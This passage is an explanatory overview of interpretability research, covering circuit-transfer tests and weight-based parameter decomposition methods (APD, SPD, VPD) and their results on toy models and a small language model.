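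Pooling models can make structural measures look more informative than they are. When the five Pythia models are pooled, the share of edges common to all conditions has a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size, but the average correlation within a model is 0.01. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that for 47 of 80 pairs of structural and functional measures, the correlation disappeared or reversed within models, which is another example of Simpson's paradox.

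A transfer test is better evidence because it compares what the circuits do. Similarly, refusal directions with different geometry had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. But a transfer test must keep only the circuit's own edges. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which can restore much of the model. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping these connections raised the accuracy of the strict core by 85 percentage points, enough to make almost any circuit appear to transfer.

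A circuit may fail to transfer because it was extracted poorly, so it helps to repeat discovery on fresh prompts of the same kind and see how much the scores vary. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this three times per condition, and *Induction Meets Biology* did it five times per task. A circuit may also transfer only because it contains more than one mechanism. The mixed circuit for arithmetic and binding, for example, works on both tasks. Transfer in both directions is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism when both circuits are small and each comes from prompts of a single kind.

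## Splitting the weights

Researchers usually train an SAE on one layer's activations without using the weights that later act on them. In January 2025, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that such methods are likely to find features that describe the statistics of the activations rather than features that the model's later computation uses. One proposed remedy is to decompose the weights instead.

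### The case against decomposing activations alone

In one of Apollo's examples, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, and the four directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In network A, the later layers use colour and shape separately. In network B, they have one unit for each combination. Both networks have the same activations at this layer, so a method based only on these activations returns the same features for both and will be wrong about one of the networks.

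An SAE with four latents would be wrong about network A. As in the example of Detroit and US cities, a single latent for "blue square" needs less total activation than separate latents for "blue" and "square", so the sparsity penalty favours one latent per combination.

Activations can also contain patterns that the network does not use. If a network's two inputs always fall on a complicated curve, the curve will show up in the activations even if the network processes the inputs independently. Other patterns are by-products of the computation. For example, ten ReLU units can approximate x², and the next layer uses only one direction in their ten-dimensional space, which cannot be identified from the activations alone.

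One reader of the post ran PCA on the activations in the x² example and found that the second component came fairly close to x², though it did not explain the network well. Another pointed out that PCA on the gradients finds the right direction. But gradients depend on the later layers, so this supports Apollo's argument. The post had already listed gradients as a possible remedy.

Another reader objected that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, which makes them a good place to start. This is a good reason to study activations, but it doesn't show how the network divides up the information. Apollo also agreed that SAEs don't always merge features. If three features from each of two groups were active at once, representing them would take six active latents if the latents were separate and nine if they were combined, so an SAE would learn the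 separate ones, even though the network might still use the combinations.

The objection that toy examples may not be relevant to real models is harder to answer, because the examples show that the error is possible but don't show how often it occurs.

### Deleting the weights an input doesn't need

A layer multiplies its input activations by a weight matrix W. Parameter decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simpler ones. In recent versions, these are rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

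W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Each subcomponent takes the dot product of the activation vector with the direction vᵢ and adds that multiple of the direction uᵢ to the output. If the dot product is zero, the subcomponent adds nothing, so a researcher could delete it without changing the output for that input.

In the toy network with three features in two neurons, the columns of the matrix are the feature directions w₁, w₂ and w₃, and each column is a subcomponent that reads one input feature. When only feature 1 is active, the other two columns are unnecessary. Deleting the column for feature 2 changes that feature's readout from −0.5 to 0, but the ReLU turns both values into 0. The two rows are also rank-one pieces that sum to the matrix, but features 2 and 3 would each need both rows. Requiring as few subcomponents as possible on each input therefore favours the columns.

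DUNE also divides weights, but one neuron at a time, by clustering inputs. Parameter decomposition can divide every matrix in the network and uses the network's final output to evaluate the result.

The first such method was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It used gradients to estimate which components mattered for each input, kept the k most important ones, and trained them to reproduce the output. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) describe APD's main problems. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, the gradient estimates were often poor, and the researcher had to choose k in advance. Even in toy models, APD found the right mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings.

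### Random ablation

Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), works as follows.

1. Split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
2. For each input, predict every subcomponent's causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1. A small neural network makes this prediction from the dot product of the activation with vᵢ.
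3. Multiply each subcomponent by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 can keep any fraction of its strength.
4. Run the network with these weights and compare its output with the original output.

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predictions together to minimise

L = L_weights + β₁L_output + β₂L_layer + β₃ Σ gᵖ

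The first term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The second is the change in the network's output when the random factors apply to every layer, and the third is the change when they apply to one layer at a time. The last term penalises importance, since otherwise the method could rate every subcomponent as important.

Deleting all the unimportant subcomponents at once would be a weaker test than scaling them by random factors. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting both changes nothing. Random factors rarely make the two cancel, so training has to treat both as important. Random factors also discourage a decomposition that works like a lookup table, with a separate subcomponent for each training example, because the subcomponents for other examples would be partly switched on and would spoil the output.

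### Toy models with known mechanisms

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey first tested SPD on toy models of superposition with 5 features in 2 dimensions and 40 features in 10. The subcomponents pointed in the same directions as the true columns (cosine similarity 1.000), and their average length was within about 1% of correct. APD's components were about 10% too short.

They then inserted an identity matrix, which leaves the activations unchanged, into the middle of each network. An activation-based dictionary could divide this step into ever more specialised latents. In the smaller network, SPD found five subcomponents for the features and two for the identity matrix, the fewest that can add up to it. APD failed on this model.

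A harder test used a network with 50 neurons that learned to approximate 100 functions, one per input feature. SPD split the input weights into 100 subcomponents, one per function, each connected to many neurons. It split the output weights into 50 subcomponents that were active together and effectively formed one large component. APD had instead divided the output weights by feature. The researchers believe SPD is right, but they had been unsure what to expect, so this result is weaker evidence than the superposition test.

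The result also depended on β₃, the weight of the importance penalty. If β₃ was too low, each feature activated many subcomponents, and if it was too high, the output component broke into roughly one piece per feature. A later change to the training method largely removed the false splitting.

SPD also succeeded when the neurons were spread over two or three layers, while APD struggled with more than two. In these toy models, the researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together, but grouping them in a real network would require an automatic method.

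*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the approach to a two-layer transformer that continued a repeated pattern, and to GPT-2 small on two sentences, one of them "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The risk with such narrow tests is that when a decomposition needs only a small part of the model, training can add new computation to the unused components, and the result no longer explains the original model.

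### Ablation chosen to do damage

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that random ablation was too weak a test for language models. When they used no stronger test, ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents made the predictions worse than random.

Random factors can miss such combinations because their effects tend to average out. Suppose 100 subcomponents have an importance of 0, and half add 1 to an output while the other half subtract 1. With random factors, the output typically changes by about 3. Keeping all the subcomponents that add 1 and deleting all those that subtract 1 changes it by 50.

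Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a second optimiser that searches for the most damaging factors. The importance values limit what this optimiser can change, so it can't alter a subcomponent with g = 1. Random ablation remains in the loss with equal weight, partly because training can otherwise stall early.

Requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In superposition, inactive circuits leave a little interference that normally cancels, and the 100 subcomponents in the example could be interference of this kind. In the evaluation, the adversary must therefore use the same factors for a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit the noise in any one text. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition should be.

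Even a rank-one matrix can combine unrelated mechanisms. In some decompositions, subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation pointed along the read direction or against it. This helped to motivate another addition in VPD, a penalty on how often a subcomponent is important, which is proportional to n log₂(1 + n) for a subcomponent that is important on n tokens. This expression is about 4,480 for a subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens, but totals about 3,990 for two that are important on 250 tokens each, so the penalty favours splitting a subcomponent that performs two tasks.

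### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use after training. On average, 205 of them, or 2.1%, were active at each token.

The table shows the loss on held-out text, where lower is better. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model needed to reach the same loss.

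| Weights used | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random ablation | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

So the active subcomponents alone predict text about as well as the model did after 12% of its training. The equivalent figure for an SAE with 16 million latents in a single layer of GPT-4 was 10%. VPD's result looks good given that it replaces weights throughout the network, but the percentages may not be comparable between such different models.

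The decomposition is only partly robust. The adversary reached a divergence of 0.83 between the original and changed predictions after 20 search steps, and a divergence of 25 after 160 steps. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of about 8. Some combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can therefore still ruin the model's predictions.

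Adversarial ablation also shows when a circuit is too simple. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched without an adversary for the subcomponents behind this prediction, they found a circuit of six that raised the probability to 0.895. With the same circuit under adversarial ablation, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search with the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability stayed at 0.443. The six subcomponents are therefore enough to produce the answer when all the others are off, but they omit most of what affects it in the full model.

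### Several behaviours in one attention head

An attention head computes a query at the current token and compares it with a key at each earlier token. The resulting scores determine how much information the head moves from each of those tokens. VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, so each score becomes a sum over pairs of one query and one key subcomponent. If a head does several jobs, its scores are therefore an additive mixture that researchers can examine pair by pair.

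In the model's second layer, one head places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on almost every token. The pair affects several heads in the layer. Deleting the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

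The same head also attends to earlier punctuation, brackets and line breaks. It does this by combining the same query subcomponent with a different key subcomponent, which is important on 16% of tokens. Averaging the head's attention would blend the two behaviours, and looking at the query subcomponent alone would not distinguish them either.

In another case, a query subcomponent for verbs such as "is" and "seems" combines with key subcomponents for "it" and "there", mainly in two other heads. This helps detect phrases such as "it is" and "there is", but sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers confirmed the previous-token result by ablation, but relied mostly on inspecting the interactions for the other two behaviours.

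### Comparison with activation-based dictionaries

Bushnaq and colleagues mainly compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders trained in the standard way. However, VPD had an advantage in this test because it trains on the network's final output, while standard transcoders train on each layer's activations.

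With training on the final output, the best transcoders did better than VPD under the conditions they had trained for. One set, which had received the original model's activations during training, increased the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But when each transcoder received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, transcoders of this kind increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the tests, which suggests that it follows the original computation more closely.

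VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as standard transcoder latents. The researchers gave a language model several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and tested whether it could pick the odd one out. VPD scored competitively once they ignored importance values below 0.1.

VPD also seems less prone to splitting one feature into many. When the number of available subcomponents grew eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used most of any extra capacity. Another test is less convincing. It found that 57% of a small transcoder's latents had more than one match in a larger dictionary, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5. Even between two VPD runs of the same size, the best similarity between write directions averaged only 0.48, so many subcomponents may have had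 no match at all.

### Scale, cost and practical use

Decomposing a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, took a lot of computation. Training ran for 400,000 steps. Judging by its dimensions, the network that predicts importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to larger models, including Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8b, but splitting selected weights in a large model would be a smaller achievement than splitting all of them.

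In a practical test, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, but standard fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. They had chosen a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents.

### Which decomposition counts as simple

Parameter decomposition narrows the choice of features but doesn't make it unique. As with unmixing activations, many different sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix. Ablation rules out many of these sets when different inputs need different subcomponents. Subcomponents that are always active together can still be rotated freely, as in the toy model's identity matrix. This does no harm if researchers treat them as one component, but that requires a rule for deciding which subcomponents to group.

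Using as few subcomponents as possible can also give the wrong answer. In network A, which uses colour and shape separately, the natural subcomponents read blue, red, square and circle, and each object needs two of them. But the activation for a red circle equals the activation for a red square plus that for a blue circle, minus that for a blue square. Three subcomponents, each tuned to one of those other objects, are therefore enough. Those objects need one subcomponent each, and a red circle needs all three. A fourth subcomponent, which no object activates, makes the subcomponents sum to the original weights. If the four objects are equally common, each needs 1.5 subcomponents on average instead of 2, so the penalties would favour this decomposition even though the network uses colour and shape.

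Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that rank and frequency are stand-ins for simplicity, and that they have no general measure of it. When they repeated VPD with different random seeds, the average similarity between a whole subcomponent and its closest match in another run was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. Standard per-layer transcoders reached 0.81 on their latents' directions, but 0.44 when trained on the final output. The researchers suggest that VPD's agreement may be low because a network has many equally faithful decompositions, though unreliable training could also explain it.
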